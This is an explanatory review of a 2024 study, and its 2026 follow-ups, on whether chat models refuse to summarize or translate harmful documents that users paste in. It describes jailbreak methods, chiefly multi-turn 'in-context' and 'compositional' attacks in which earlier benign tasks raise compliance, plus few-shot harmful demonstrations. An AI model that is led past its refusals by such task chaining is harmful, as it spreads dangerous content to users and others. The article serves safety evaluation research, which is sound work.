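# Summarizing and translating harmful text: the study of language model refusals by Fu and colleagues (ACL 2024)

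## What the study asked and how it measured refusal

Chat models that refuse harmful questions will sometimes still work on a harmful text that a user pastes in. In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that how often models do this depends heavily on the task. The models refused translation most often. Llama-2-7B, a small chat model from Meta, translated under 8% of the documents in the main collection and summarized about 26%.

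In the title, "NLP" stands for natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and "tasks" are standard jobs such as summarizing and translating. Yu Fu, Yufei Li, Cong Liu and Yue Dong worked at the University of California, Riverside, and Wen Xiao at Microsoft. Fu and colleagues posted a first version on 12 December 2023 and a revision on 6 June 2024. The paper appeared that August in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference in the field. The revision added tests on Google's Gemini and a section on limitations. It also corrected a table in which the first version had swapped the names of two datasets, so the 2024 text is the better source for quoting numbers.

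### Questions and supplied texts

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. Developers then train it further to make it a useful assistant. In instruction tuning, they show the model many example tasks, each with an instruction and a good response, until it follows instructions in general. These tasks commonly include summarization and translation. In safety training, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. This basic approach has lasted, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) still places "safety alignment" in post-training, the work developers do after a model has learned to continue text.

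A refusal is a reply that declines the request, usually with an apology and a reason. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

Most research on refusals and jailbreaks uses questions, such as how to make a bomb, where the model has to supply the knowledge. Fu and colleagues study what they call conditional text generation, in which the user supplies a text and asks the model to do something with it. The user already has the harmful content, and the task determines how much of it the model repeats. A translation carries all of it into another language, a summary keeps the gist, and a one-word label for the text's sentiment keeps almost nothing. An instruction like "translate this article" is harmless, so a model that refuses must be reacting to the article.

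Fu and colleagues asked whether models trained to refuse harmful questions also refuse to work on harmful texts supplied to them, and whether they do so equally across tasks such as summarizing and translating. They suspected that models often would not refuse, because safety training data consist mostly of questions and answers, while instruction tuning covers a wide range of tasks.

### The documents

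To test this, Fu and colleagues needed many texts that a model should treat with caution. They collected these by bypassing models' refusals and saving the output, which they call safety-sensitive documents.

Fu and colleagues began with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set for jailbreaks. They used an automated attack to get two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, to answer these requests. They also reused intermediate prompts from the attack, so one request could produce many texts, for a total of 8,386. They then used a language detector to remove non-English texts, which left 7,573. Many of these were repetitive, so they dropped any text in which fewer than 25% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) were distinct. The remaining 6,985 documents, about 13 per original request, make up the "Full" set.

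The project page for *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* lists the average length as 1,520 tokens. This looks doubtful because the five documents in the paper's appendix run to a few hundred words each, which would fit 1,520 characters much better.

The study counts a document as "safety-sensitive" if a model wrote it under adversarial attack, and no person checked whether each text was in fact dangerous. The five documents in the appendix vary. One is a series of absurd fake news stories about zombies and aliens, and another is a phishing email followed by advice on how to spot phishing emails. Most also begin with a line that identifies the content, as a chatbot's reply does when it complies with a request. Real harmful documents that a moderator or researcher might want translated would often lack such a line.

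Fu and colleagues' definition requires the source models to be "highly safety-aligned", in contrast to datasets built from models that answer nearly anything. Yet a footnote lists Vicuna-7B, one of their source models, among those that carry out tasks on harmful documents almost 100% of the time, and excludes it from the tests for that reason. Both statements can be true, since Vicuna might refuse a harmful question and still summarize a harmful text, but "highly safety-aligned" is a generous description of such a model. Fu and colleagues do not report how many of the 6,985 documents came from Vicuna. The rest came from Llama-2-7B, which is also one of the two main models under test, so it was sometimes tested on text it had written itself.

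From the Full set they drew three subsets of 1,000 documents:

- **Diverse-Topic.** A clustering algorithm sorted the documents into 1,000 groups by meaning, and Fu and colleagues took one from each. The aim was to stop a few requests with many near-identical answers from dominating the results. Some overlap has to remain, since 1,000 documents can't come from 520 different requests.
- **Most-Harmful.** These are the 1,000 documents with the highest scores from Detoxify, a program that rates how toxic a text is.
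- **Least-Harmful.** These are the 1,000 with the lowest scores from the same program. Detoxify responds to things like insults and threats, so a politely worded set of dangerous instructions could easily land here.

A fifth set came from *BeaverTails* (2023), an existing public dataset of questions and answers that people have labelled safe or harmful. Its questions build on a collection that Anthropic had released for testing models. Fu and colleagues took the answers labelled harmful in the 30,000-item version and kept the 1,000 longest. Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, wrote these answers, so no attack was needed to produce them. A pattern that also appears in this set therefore can't be a quirk of jailbroken text.

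### The eight conditions

Fu and colleagues gave the model each document eight times, each time with a different instruction or with none. They adapted the instructions from FLAN, a collection for instruction tuning.

| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Summarization | A request for a summary in three sentences, then the document |
| Translation | A request to translate from English into Chinese, then the document |
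| Question answering | A question about the document, then the document |
| Sentiment | A question about the document's sentiment, then the document |
| Next sentence | The document, then a request to write the next sentence |
| Capitalization | The document in lower case, then a request to restore the capitals |
| Topic | The document, then a choice of business, science and technology, world, sport or none |
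| No instruction | The document alone |

For the question-answering task, a separate model wrote a question based on each document. These questions are much narrower than the open questions usual in jailbreak research, because the answer is supposed to be in the document.

The condition with no instruction is the control. A model might refuse to translate a document because of the translation task, or because it would refuse that document whatever the instruction. Sending the document alone gives a rough measure of how the model responds to the text itself. If a task's success rate is well above this baseline, the instruction has made the model less likely to refuse, and if it is below, the instruction has made refusal more likely. The control is loose because, with no task to carry out, any reply that doesn't look like a refusal counts as a success, including a comment on how unpleasant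 the document is.

The tasks also differ in where the instruction appears, which is before the document in four of them and after it in three. A model may respond differently when the instruction follows a long harmful text, and the design can't separate this effect from that of the task itself. This matters little for the central comparison, because summarization and translation both put the instruction first. The wording of the instructions doesn't seem to explain the differences between tasks either, since they remained when Fu and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on the Full set with five phrasings of each instruction.

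### Counting refusals

The main measure is the task process rate, the share of documents on which the model carries out the task. Fu and colleagues calculate it by searching each reply for just over a dozen English phrases listed in the appendix, among them "I apologize", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A reply that contains any of these phrases counts as a refusal, and every other reply counts as the task carried out. The method comes from earlier work on jailbreaks. Fu and colleagues treat a higher rate as a sign of weaker safety training for that task.

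So the rate measures the absence of certain phrases, and a reply can lack them without completing the task. In one example from the appendix, Gemini was asked to summarize a document about homemade firearms. It produced three sentences of caution: such guns are illegal in many places, distributing a manual can have legal consequences, and people should obey the law. The reply contains none of the listed phrases, and Fu and colleagues present it as a case where Gemini processed the document, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about the document's contents.

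The phrase list fails more plainly when a refusal isn't in English. In two further examples in the appendix, Gemini replies in Chinese with an apology and a statement that it cannot translate such material. These replies contain none of the list's English phrases, so the list would count both as completed translations. Yet Fu and colleagues report only 4 translations out of 100 for Gemini in the setting these examples come from. Either they caught the Chinese refusals some other way or there were very few of them, and they don't explain which. This matters less for Llama-2, because the refusals to translate that they print are in English and use phrases from the list.

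The list lacks "I can't" and "I'm unable to", both of which appear in the list that *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) uses for the same purpose. It also contains the ungrammatical "As an language model", which doesn't match a refusal that opens with the correct "As a language model". A refusal in any of these forms counts as a completed task unless it includes another listed phrase.

Helpful replies that would be counted as refusals are just as easy to find. The entry "As an" would match a summary that contains the words "As an example". *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) started from the same earlier method but removed "As an" and two longer variants because they kept appearing in helpful replies. The capitalization task is especially prone to this error, because a correct answer reproduces the document. If the document contains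 "I cannot" or "Hello!" (also on the list), that answer counts as a refusal. How often this happened depends on whether the whole reply was searched or only its start, which Fu and colleagues' paper leaves unclear. The appendix describes a search for the phrases in the output, while the limitations section calls them prefixes.

Other researchers who have checked phrase matching have reached mixed conclusions about its accuracy. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* found only a minor gap between phrase matching and human labels on harmful requests, though it still used a trained classifier for its main safety results. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the method largely ineffective for establishing that a model complied. The failures it reports came from experiments that altered the model's internal workings and could make it unstable, so they probably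 overstate the problem for Fu and colleagues, who ran their models unaltered. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) has people review the replies after the phrase search, an obvious but labor-intensive remedy. Phrase matching is still in use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases as its primary measure on about 215,000 replies, with a language model as a second judge. It also counts blocked requests and replies under ten characters as refusals, two cases that a phrase search alone gets wrong.

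Some of these errors would make the measured gap between translation and summarization smaller than the true one. Missed Chinese refusals would raise the translation rate. A finished English summary might also contain an English refusal phrase by accident, which would lower the summarization rate, while a finished Chinese translation rarely would. Summaries that are really warnings, like Gemini's, would have the opposite effect and make the measured gap too large. I can't reliably guess the net effect, and Fu and colleagues don't count any of these errors, though they acknowledge that later research needs a more refined method.

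Fu and colleagues also scored the outputs for harmfulness as a second measure. They used a moderation model, trained on BeaverTails, that takes a question and an answer and gives a probability for each of several categories of harm. They gave it the request that had originally produced the document, along with the tested model's output on the task, and took the highest probability in any category as the score. Summaries, translations and recapitalized texts scored high, and sentiment verdicts scored low. This would be expected if the models were really doing the tasks, since a faithful summary of a harmful text keeps some of the harm. Fu and colleagues also checked outputs by hand and found that the models mostly followed the instructions, though they give no figures for this check.

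The score is indirect evidence at best, because it detects harmful content and doesn't measure how good a summary is. It is also less suited to the translations, which are in Chinese, because BeaverTails is an English dataset. The translations can be rough. One by Llama-2 in the appendix leaves whole English phrases untranslated and contains a fragment of Cyrillic, yet it counts as an ordinary translation under the phrase count.

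## Which tasks models carried out on harmful documents

### Llama-2

Fu and colleagues ran their main tests on two versions of Llama-2, 7B and 13B, named for their 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table shows each version's task process rate when the conversation contained no earlier task.

| Condition | 7B, Full set | 7B, BeaverTails | 13B, Full set | 13B, BeaverTails |
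|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 26.0% | 34.4% | 28.5% | 45.9% |
| Sentiment | 18.9% | 34.9% | 19.7% | 43.1% |
| Capitalization | 16.0% | 30.1% | 22.0% | 37.2% |
| Question answering | 12.8% | 30.4% | 11.3% | 20.8% |
| Topic | 12.7% | 22.7% | 16.6% | 33.0% |
| No instruction | 11.6% | 32.1% | 11.2% | 28.6% |
| Next sentence | 8.7% | 19.2% | 15.6% | 28.9% |
| Translation | 7.7% | 7.7% | 10.5% | 16.3% |

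Fu and colleagues report the 7B figures for BeaverTails directly. The other three columns are calculated from a later experiment, for which they give the rate after an earlier task and the percentage change from the original rate. For example, the 7B model's summarization rate on the Full set rose by 7.9% to 28.07%, so the original rate was 28.07 / 1.079, or 26.0%.

On the Full set, the 7B model summarized more than three times as many documents as it translated, but it still refused to summarize about three in four. The paper's abstract says that models "can effectively summarize malicious long documents", which makes success sound much more common than it was.

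Fu and colleagues also write that summarization was consistently the least guarded task and translation the best guarded. This is nearly right. Across the ten combinations of two models and five document sets, the models carried out summarization most often in all but one. The exception was the 7B model on BeaverTails, which carried out sentiment analysis more often by five documents in a thousand. Translation had the lowest rate in nine of the ten, though once by a single document. The exception was the 13B model on the Least-Harmful set, which translated 22.3% of the documents and answered questions about 20.4%.

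The condition with no instruction gives some idea of why summarization and translation differ. On the Full set, the 7B model replied without a refusal phrase to 11.6% of documents sent alone. Asking for a summary more than doubled that rate, while asking for a translation lowered it by about four points. On BeaverTails, the rate for documents sent alone was 32.1%. Asking for a summary made little difference, and asking for a translation cut the rate by three quarters. The comparison is rough because sending a document alone is a loose control.

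The 7B model also summarized and translated less often when the documents were more harmful. Its summarization rate fell from 39.0% on the Least-Harmful set to 17.4% on the Most-Harmful set, and its translation rate fell from 19.0% to 2.3%.

The models refused translation most and summarization least, although translations and summaries both scored high for harm. The 7B model also refused to judge the sentiment of about four in five documents in the Full set, even though sentiment verdicts scored low for harm. These results didn't fit Fu and colleagues' expectation that the models would refuse most often when the output would keep most of the document's harm. Fu and colleagues also say that summarization and capitalization had the highest process rates. That is true of the Diverse-Topic set, but on BeaverTails capitalization came fifth out of eight for the 7B model.

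### Gemini and GPT-4

To see whether the gap existed in larger models, Fu and colleagues gave Gemini-pro the first 100 documents of the Diverse-Topic set, once in a single long chat and once with a new chat for each document.

| Gemini-pro, 100 documents | Summarized | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| One long chat | 28 | 4 |
| A new chat for each document | 42 | 39 |

The main text reports results only for the long chat, from which Fu and colleagues conclude that Gemini behaves like Llama-2. The appendix gives the results for new chats, where the gap is only three documents in a hundred and could easily be chance.

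The new chats are the fairer comparison with Llama-2, because the Llama-2 tests also had no earlier material in the conversation. They are also closer to ordinary use, since few people paste a hundred harmful documents into one chat. The large gap appeared only when earlier documents and replies stayed in the conversation. Perhaps Gemini refused a few translations early on and then kept refusing them, but Fu and colleagues did not test this. Their claim of a general gap between the two tasks therefore rests mostly on the Llama-2 results.

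The figure of 39 may be too high because the phrase list misses Gemini's refusals in Chinese. If that figure includes some of those refusals, the true gap in new chats was larger.

There is much less evidence on GPT-4. Fu and colleagues tested a few documents by hand and report individual examples, including one in which GPT-4 refuses a direct request to translate a document. They give no rates, so it is unclear how often GPT-4 refuses such requests.

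### A test on newer models

In March 2026 a second group, Chu, Qu and colleagues, ran a larger test that gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts with nine different tasks. Their paper, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, found translation at the other end of the ranking.

Chu and colleagues made the harmful texts with an "uncensored" model, one trained to comply with any request, so they needed no jailbreak. The model wrote questions in ten categories of harm, such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence, taken from OpenAI's moderation policy. After removing weak or repeated questions, they kept 50 per category and had the model answer each one five times. They then ran the 2,500 answers through OpenAI's Moderation tool, an automatic classifier of harmful text, and kept the 1,357 that it flagged, which averaged about 311 tokens. Two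 people checked 400 of these and judged them all harmful.

Each model produced 12,213 replies, one for every pairing of text and task. Chu and colleagues used the same Moderation tool to decide whether each reply was harmful. In a check of 600 replies, its labels matched human labels about 80% of the time. The table gives the share of harmful replies for each task, averaged over the nine models.

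| Task | What the model had to do | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate the text into traditional Chinese | 51.2% |
| Summarization | Write a detailed summary in bullet points | 40.0% |
| Explanation | Explain the text with examples | 35.2% |
| Story writing | Write a story based on the text | 32.5% |
| Polishing | Improve the writing | 31.9% |
| Extension | Complete and extend the text | 26.8% |
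| Dissemination | Suggest ways to spread the content to the public | 14.5% |
| Style writing | Write posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's style | 9.5% |
| Topic writing | Write posts about the same group on the text's topic | 7.1% |

Chu and colleagues call all nine tasks harmless when considered apart from the text. This is reasonable for translation and summarization but hard to accept for dissemination, where the user asks for help spreading whatever the text contains.

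How often models gave harmful replies varied widely by type of harm. A text with graphic violence led to harmful replies on an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for a text in the hate category.

The models differed even more. Averaged over the tasks, the share of harmful replies was 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 43.8% for Qwen3 (an open-weight model from Alibaba), 38.9% for Gemini-3-Pro and 35.5% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did worse on this measure than OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo, whose share was 21.7%. Among Meta's models, the share fell from 8.7% for Llama-2-7B to 4.3% for the newer Llama-3-8B.

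A higher share of harmful replies may reflect greater ability rather than weaker safety training. A model that translates badly or misses the point of a text will produce fewer harmful replies, so it looks safer on this measure. Chu and colleagues noticed something like this among three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the versions that ranked higher on a public leaderboard also gave more harmful replies, though three versions are too few to establish a pattern.

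GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro are the newest models tested in this line of work. There seems to be no published similar test on models from late 2026.

### How the order can reverse

The two studies appear to contradict each other because they count different things. Fu and colleagues count replies without a refusal phrase, and Chu and colleagues count replies with harmful content. A model can carry out a task without producing anything harmful, especially when the task is a summary. One reply printed by Chu and colleagues describes a racist text as containing slurs, blanks out the slurs and says that people should avoid them. Human labelers and the Moderation tool both counted it as harmless. A search for refusal phrases would probably count it as a completed task. Translation leaves much less room to soften a text, so a completed translation will usually be as harmful as the original.

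Fu and colleagues left Vicuna-7B out of their tests because it almost never refused, but Chu and colleagues found harmful content in only 43.2% of replies from a slightly later version. The two studies used different tasks, which explains some of the gap between how rarely the model refused and how often its replies were harmful. Much of the gap probably comes from replies that were neither refusals nor harmful.

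*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports the same problem. It used an automated audit to check 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had labelled non-harmful. The audit classed 40.0% as genuine refusals, while another 51.5% either objected to the language or gave no usable answer.

The 2026 results put a rough lower limit on how often a model carried out each task, because a reply with harmful content was at most a partial refusal. They don't show that models refused to summarize more often than they refused to translate. For Qwen3, 95.6% of translations were harmful, so it can't have refused many. (The paper's text gives the highest translation rate as 79.6%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its table has the higher figure for Qwen3.) Of Qwen3's summaries, 74.0% were harmful, and the remaining 26% could be refusals, mild summaries or a mixture.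 Gemini-3-Pro gave harmful translations of 61.4% of the texts. These rates are strong evidence that translation is poorly guarded in some models, whichever task models refuse more often.

The texts and instructions also differed. The documents in the 2024 study came mostly from requests for help with crimes and other misuse, while the 2026 set includes many sexual texts and texts about self-harm. Models were told to write a three-sentence summary in 2024 and a detailed one in 2026. A detailed summary should keep more of the harmful content, so the change in instructions probably made the reversal smaller.

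Both studies found Llama-2-7B strict. Fu and colleagues found rates between 7.7% and 26.0% on the Full set, depending on the task. Chu and colleagues report harmful content in 8.7% of its replies over their nine tasks. Their separate count of harmful replies per text, 0.68 out of nine, gives 7.6%, and they don't explain the mismatch. The model gave no harmful replies for the 94 hate texts, but for texts with graphic violence it gave them on about 3.3 of the nine tasks. These results are compatible with those of Fu and colleagues but don't replicate them, because an average over nine tasks can't confirm or refute the gap between summarization and translation.

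A smaller test that counts refusals directly gives some support to the order of tasks in the 2024 paper. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short texts, some with sensitive wording, and had another model classify the replies. Llama-3.1-8B refused 18 of 49 requests to translate into Hindi (36.7%), 13 of 47 requests to identify the sentiment (27.7%), and 3 of 186 requests to label each word's part of speech (1.6%). The difference between translation and sentiment is too small to mean much with so few texts, and the test did not include summarization. Still, translation had the highest refusal rate of the tasks they classed as benign, this time with a newer Llama model and a different target language.

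### Why refusal might depend on the task

Fu and colleagues attribute the gaps to the imbalance they had suspected from the start between broad instruction tuning and safety training built on questions. In their view, a model gets little practice refusing routine instructions that come with harmful text.

This could explain why a model that refuses a harmful question will sometimes summarize a harmful document, but it does much less to explain why the same model refuses to translate that document. Fu and colleagues point out that translation is also a standard part of instruction tuning, so the imbalance should leave it about as vulnerable as summarization. Some other difference between the two tasks would have to explain the refusals. It could be that a translation repeats the whole text, but capitalization does too, and Llama-2 refused that less often. Llama-2's weakness in Chinese could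 also be the reason. Fu and colleagues tested neither explanation.

Fu and colleagues mainly tested the explanation by comparing documents of different lengths. They reasoned that if safety training uses short texts, models should refuse long documents less often. From BeaverTails, they took the 1,000 longest harmful answers, the 1,000 shortest and 1,000 at random. For most tasks, the model carried out the task most often on the longest documents. The exceptions were capitalization and next sentence, which they attribute to these tasks being rare in instruction tuning.

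This evidence is indirect because Fu and colleagues did not change a model's training and measure the effect. Long answers also differ from short ones in more than length. They may cover different topics or surround the worst material with harmless sentences. The explanation of the two exceptions also came after the results. The capitalization result may simply reflect that a correct output is more likely to contain a listed refusal phrase by accident when the document is longer.

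To test the effect of length while keeping the content the same, Chu and colleagues shortened the 94 hate texts to about 100 tokens each, repeated each one to make longer inputs, and asked six models to translate them. Length made little difference for Gemma (from Google), Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, apart from a small drop when the repetition confused the models. For Llama-2 and Llama-3, the share of harmful translations rose by up to 7.8 and 21.1 percentage points, but only when the input was near the test's maximum length. Length by itself therefore seems to matter for the Llama models, but it doesn't look like a general weakness of safety-trained models, although a text repeated many times is a strange substitute for a long document.

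The premise that safety training neglects these tasks has better support. Chu and colleagues read 500 samples from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset for training models to be helpful and harmless, and found none resembling a translation task. If the samples were random, such cases could still make up as much as 0.6% of the dataset, but they are clearly rare. Companies also use private data, which may differ. And if missing examples were the only cause, translation should have been a weak point in Llama-2, but it was the best-guarded task.

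Two studies of translation are more relevant to the explanation because they compare models with different training. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) used Llama 3 to translate toxic text so that a classifier could detect it, and the model sometimes refused. A version with further training on translation refused less often in every language tested. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 8% of requests to translate social media posts and similar texts when told to preserve profanity. Tower-7B, a translation model built on Llama-2, did not refuse these requests.

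Both results fit the idea that training a model to be useful at a task makes it less likely to refuse that task. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the extra translation training weakened refusals of every kind. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred examples of further training undid a model's safety training. Tower-7B may also have started from a version of Llama-2 that had never learned to refuse.

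The models often seem able to recognize the harm. Chu and colleagues asked six models to translate the 94 hate texts, with and without an instruction to check first whether the text broke the rules. With the check, the share of harmful translations fell below 5% for five models and from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Telling the models to skip any check changed little, except for GPT-4 Turbo, whose share rose by 23.4 percentage points.

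Chu and colleagues conclude that models can tell harmful texts from harmless ones but don't always use this ability. Showing that models can tell them apart requires harmless texts for comparison, and this test used only hate texts. An instruction to look for violations might also make a model refuse harmless documents, because it suggests that the user expects a violation.

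## How an earlier task changed the next answer

### Summarizing first

In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues asked Llama-2 to summarize a document and then, in the same conversation, gave it another task on the same document. They call this an in-context attack because the earlier exchange is part of the context, the input from which a model generates its next reply. They expected a model that had responded to a harmful text once to keep responding when the task changed.

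Asking for a summary first had a large effect on translation with the 7B model. On the Most-Harmful set, the model translated 2.3% of documents when translation was the only request and 21.0% after a request for a summary. Fu and colleagues highlight this as an 813% increase, since (21.0 − 2.3) / 2.3 = 8.13. The increase is 18.7 percentage points, or 187 more translations in a set of 1,000 documents, though the model still refused to translate nearly four in five documents.

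| Documents | 7B, translation only | 7B, after summarization | 13B, translation only | 13B, after summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.7% | 29.2% | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| Diverse-Topic | 10.1% | 41.1% | 13.4% | 26.2% |
| Most-Harmful | 2.3% | 21.0% | 5.7% | 11.0% |
| Least-Harmful | 19.0% | 40.9% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| BeaverTails | 7.7% | 32.8% | 16.3% | 27.6% |

The increase looks so large because the starting rate was so low. For the 7B model, the Most-Harmful set had the smallest gain of the five sets in percentage points, and the Diverse-Topic set had the largest, at 31.0 points.

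Rates for other tasks also rose. On the Full set, the 7B model's rate went from 18.9% to 75.2% for sentiment and from 12.8% to 26.1% for question answering. Asking for a summary a second time (26.0% to 28.1%) or sending the document again with no instruction (11.6% to 13.3%) made little difference.

Fu and colleagues call the 13B results "essentially identical" to those of the 7B model. This fits question answering on the Full set, which rose by 13.3 points in the 7B model and 12.0 in the 13B model, but not translation, which rose by 19 to 31 points in the 7B model and only 5 to 13 in the 13B model, depending on the documents. A second request for a summary slightly raised rates on all five sets for the 7B model and slightly lowered them on all five for the 13B model. On the Full set, the 13B model also gained more on documents sent alone (7.2 points) than on translation (5.2 points). Perhaps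 the earlier summary made the 13B model a little less likely to refuse those documents whatever the task.

GPT-4, which refused a direct request to translate one document in the appendix, translated it after first summarizing it.

### Changing the first task

Fu and colleagues then tried all eight conditions as the first request, using the 7B model and the BeaverTails documents. The table shows the rates for four of the second tasks. The last column is an unweighted average over all eight, calculated from their figures.

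| First task | Summarization next | Translation next | Question answering next | Sentiment next | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 7.7% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 26.4% |
| Summarization | 44.8% | 32.8% | 33.3% | 71.6% | 38.9% |
| Question answering | 49.9% | 29.1% | 24.6% | 72.3% | 36.7% |
| No instruction | 51.2% | 26.1% | 29.5% | 73.0% | 36.4% |
| Sentiment | 47.6% | 32.6% | 33.8% | 44.7% | 36.1% |
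| Capitalization | 46.5% | 25.4% | 32.3% | 73.0% | 35.8% |
| Topic | 48.1% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 71.5% | 35.4% |
| Next sentence | 47.3% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 76.5% | 32.2% |
| Translation | 32.0% | 8.6% | 18.4% | 66.3% | 23.6% |

The rate for summarization after summarization is 44.8% in this comparison but 35.9% in two other places in the paper, although the other seven figures for summarization as the first task agree. The 13B model's rate for the same pair of tasks is also 44.8%, so the higher figure may be a copying error. The mismatch appears in both the first version of the paper and the revision. Using the lower figure doesn't change the ranking, since summarization still has the highest average, at 37.8%.

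Fu and colleagues say that the less guarded a task is, the better it works as a first task. Summarization worked best and translation worst, which fits this claim. But six of the eight first tasks have averages within 3.5 points of each other, so most of the pattern comes from translation and next sentence, which the model refused most often on these documents.

Making two requests isn't enough by itself to raise the rate. When Fu and colleagues asked for the same task twice, the rate fell in five of the eight conditions. For question answering, it dropped from 30.4% to 24.6%.

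Asking for a translation first lowered the rates for six of the eight second tasks. The rate fell to 18.4% for question answering and from 32.1% to 13.8% for documents sent alone. It rose for the other two tasks, by less than a percentage point for translation and to 66.3% for sentiment. The sentiment rate rose after every first task.

The sentiment result is odd, because the model had refused to translate most of these documents. If it refused the first request at its usual rate, it translated only 7.7% of them. Even if it then judged the sentiment of every document it had translated, that would account for only 7.7 of the 66.3 points. The remaining 58.6 points would have to come from documents it had just refused to translate. So the model would have given a sentiment verdict after at least 63% of its refusals, compared with 35% of documents when sentiment was the only request. (This assumes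 that the refusals stayed in the conversation, which Fu and colleagues don't spell out.)

### Two earlier tasks

In a compositional attack, the model received two earlier tasks on the document, summarization and then sentiment analysis, before the task being tested. On the Diverse-Topic set, the translation rate rose from 10.1% with no earlier task to 41.1% after one and 61.0% after two. The rate for question answering rose from 10.2% to 34.5% and then to 56.3%.

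The second step added less on BeaverTails. Translation rose from 32.8% to 50.7%, but question answering stayed at 33.3% and sentiment fell from 71.6% to 67.4%. Fu and colleagues suggest that longer chains might work better, but they did not test any.

Fu and colleagues interpret the results as a gradual weakening of the model's safety training. A simpler explanation is that the sentiment task changed what came just before the translation request. After the summary task, the model judged the sentiment of 58.8% of the Diverse-Topic documents, so the translation request usually followed a task the model had carried out. When the summary was the only earlier task, the translation request more often followed a refusal.

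### Earlier tasks on a different document

So far, the earlier tasks and the final task all used the same harmful document. Fu and colleagues also ran a version in which the summary and sentiment analysis used a fixed document, and only the final task used the document under test. They tried three fixed documents: a very harmful one, one of the least harmful, and a harmless one from BeaverTails.

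This is the most informative experiment in the paper for explaining the effect, because it separates an earlier task from earlier harmful content.

| Document used for the earlier tasks | Most-Harmful set, translated | Most-Harmful set, summarized | Least-Harmful set, translated | Least-Harmful set, summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier tasks | 2.3% | 17.4% | 19.0% | 39.0% |
| The document under test | 36.7% | 47.5% | 58.2% | 67.6% |
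| Fixed, most harmful | 39.6% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 85.7% |
| Fixed, least harmful | 37.1% | 56.3% | 59.5% | 83.0% |
| Fixed, harmless | 43.9% | 57.7% | 68.4% | 82.1% |

After two tasks on a harmless document, the model translated 43.9% of the Most-Harmful documents, compared with 36.7% when the earlier tasks used the same harmful document. Across both sets and all eight final tasks, starting with a harmless document gave the higher rate in 12 of 16 comparisons and a rate less than one percentage point lower in the other four.

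Fu and colleagues write that the least harmful document worked better than the most harmful one for all tasks. Their figures mostly contradict this. The most harmful document gave the higher rate in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the least harmful one did so only for sentiment and capitalization. The claim would be nearly right for the harmless document, which gave a higher rate than the most harmful one in 14 of 16 comparisons.

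The experiment used only one document of each kind, so small differences in results between kinds could come from the documents' length or topic. The paper also gives two different sources for the harmful documents (BeaverTails in the text, the Most-Harmful and Least-Harmful sets in a caption). The main result, a rise from 2.3% to 43.9%, is far too large for either problem to explain.

### Contamination or persistence

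Fu and colleagues offer two explanations for why earlier tasks matter. The first is "context contamination", the idea that responding to harmful material makes a model more willing to respond to more of it. After the fixed-document experiment, they suggest "inertia", in which a model that has begun to answer keeps answering without reassessing the harm. They take this as a sign that the model has put usefulness ahead of safety, which fits their explanation based on unbalanced training.

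The harmless document is strong evidence that contamination is not the only cause, because it had a large effect without putting anything harmful into the conversation. Inertia could also make a model that has refused once more likely to refuse again. That would explain why translation was such a poor first task, and perhaps why Gemini translated so little in one long chat.

But this kind of persistence can't explain everything either. The sentiment rates rose after requests that the model had mostly refused. A smaller anomaly appears on the Most-Harmful set, where the 7B model summarized 17.4% of the documents when asked only for a summary, but translated 21.0% after a request for a summary. If the model refused the first request at its usual rate, some of those translations must have followed a refused summary.

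Fu and colleagues could have tested this by splitting the second answers according to whether the model had refused the first request, but they report no such split. It would be useful but not conclusive, because the documents a model agrees to summarize are probably milder, and it might have translated them anyway. In a cleaner test, researchers would write the model's first reply themselves, as either an acceptance or a refusal, and combine each version with a harmful and a harmless first document. The second answer should then depend mostly on the harmfulness of the first document if contamination is the cause, and mostly on the first reply if persistence is.

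### Harmful examples in the prompt

Research on harmful examples gives some support to the idea of contamination. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) began prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then added a new harmful question. Llama-2 answered none of the AdvBench requests after one such example, 12% after five, and 58% after ten.

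They also tested the reverse, using examples of refusals, and found that fewer were needed. One example cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama-2 from 21% to zero. Against another attack, one example cut the rate from 26% to 16%, and two cut it to 2%.

Wei and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. They treat a chatbot's replies as a mixture of harmful and safe behavior, with a small weight λ on the harmful part and 1 − λ on the safe part. Harmful examples shift the weight one way and refusals shift it the other. To bring the chatbot within a distance ε of fully harmful behavior, it is enough to have

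(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

harmful examples, where Δ measures how different the two kinds of behavior are. For refusals, 1 − λ replaces λ. With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 7.6/Δ harmful examples but only 3.0/Δ refusals.

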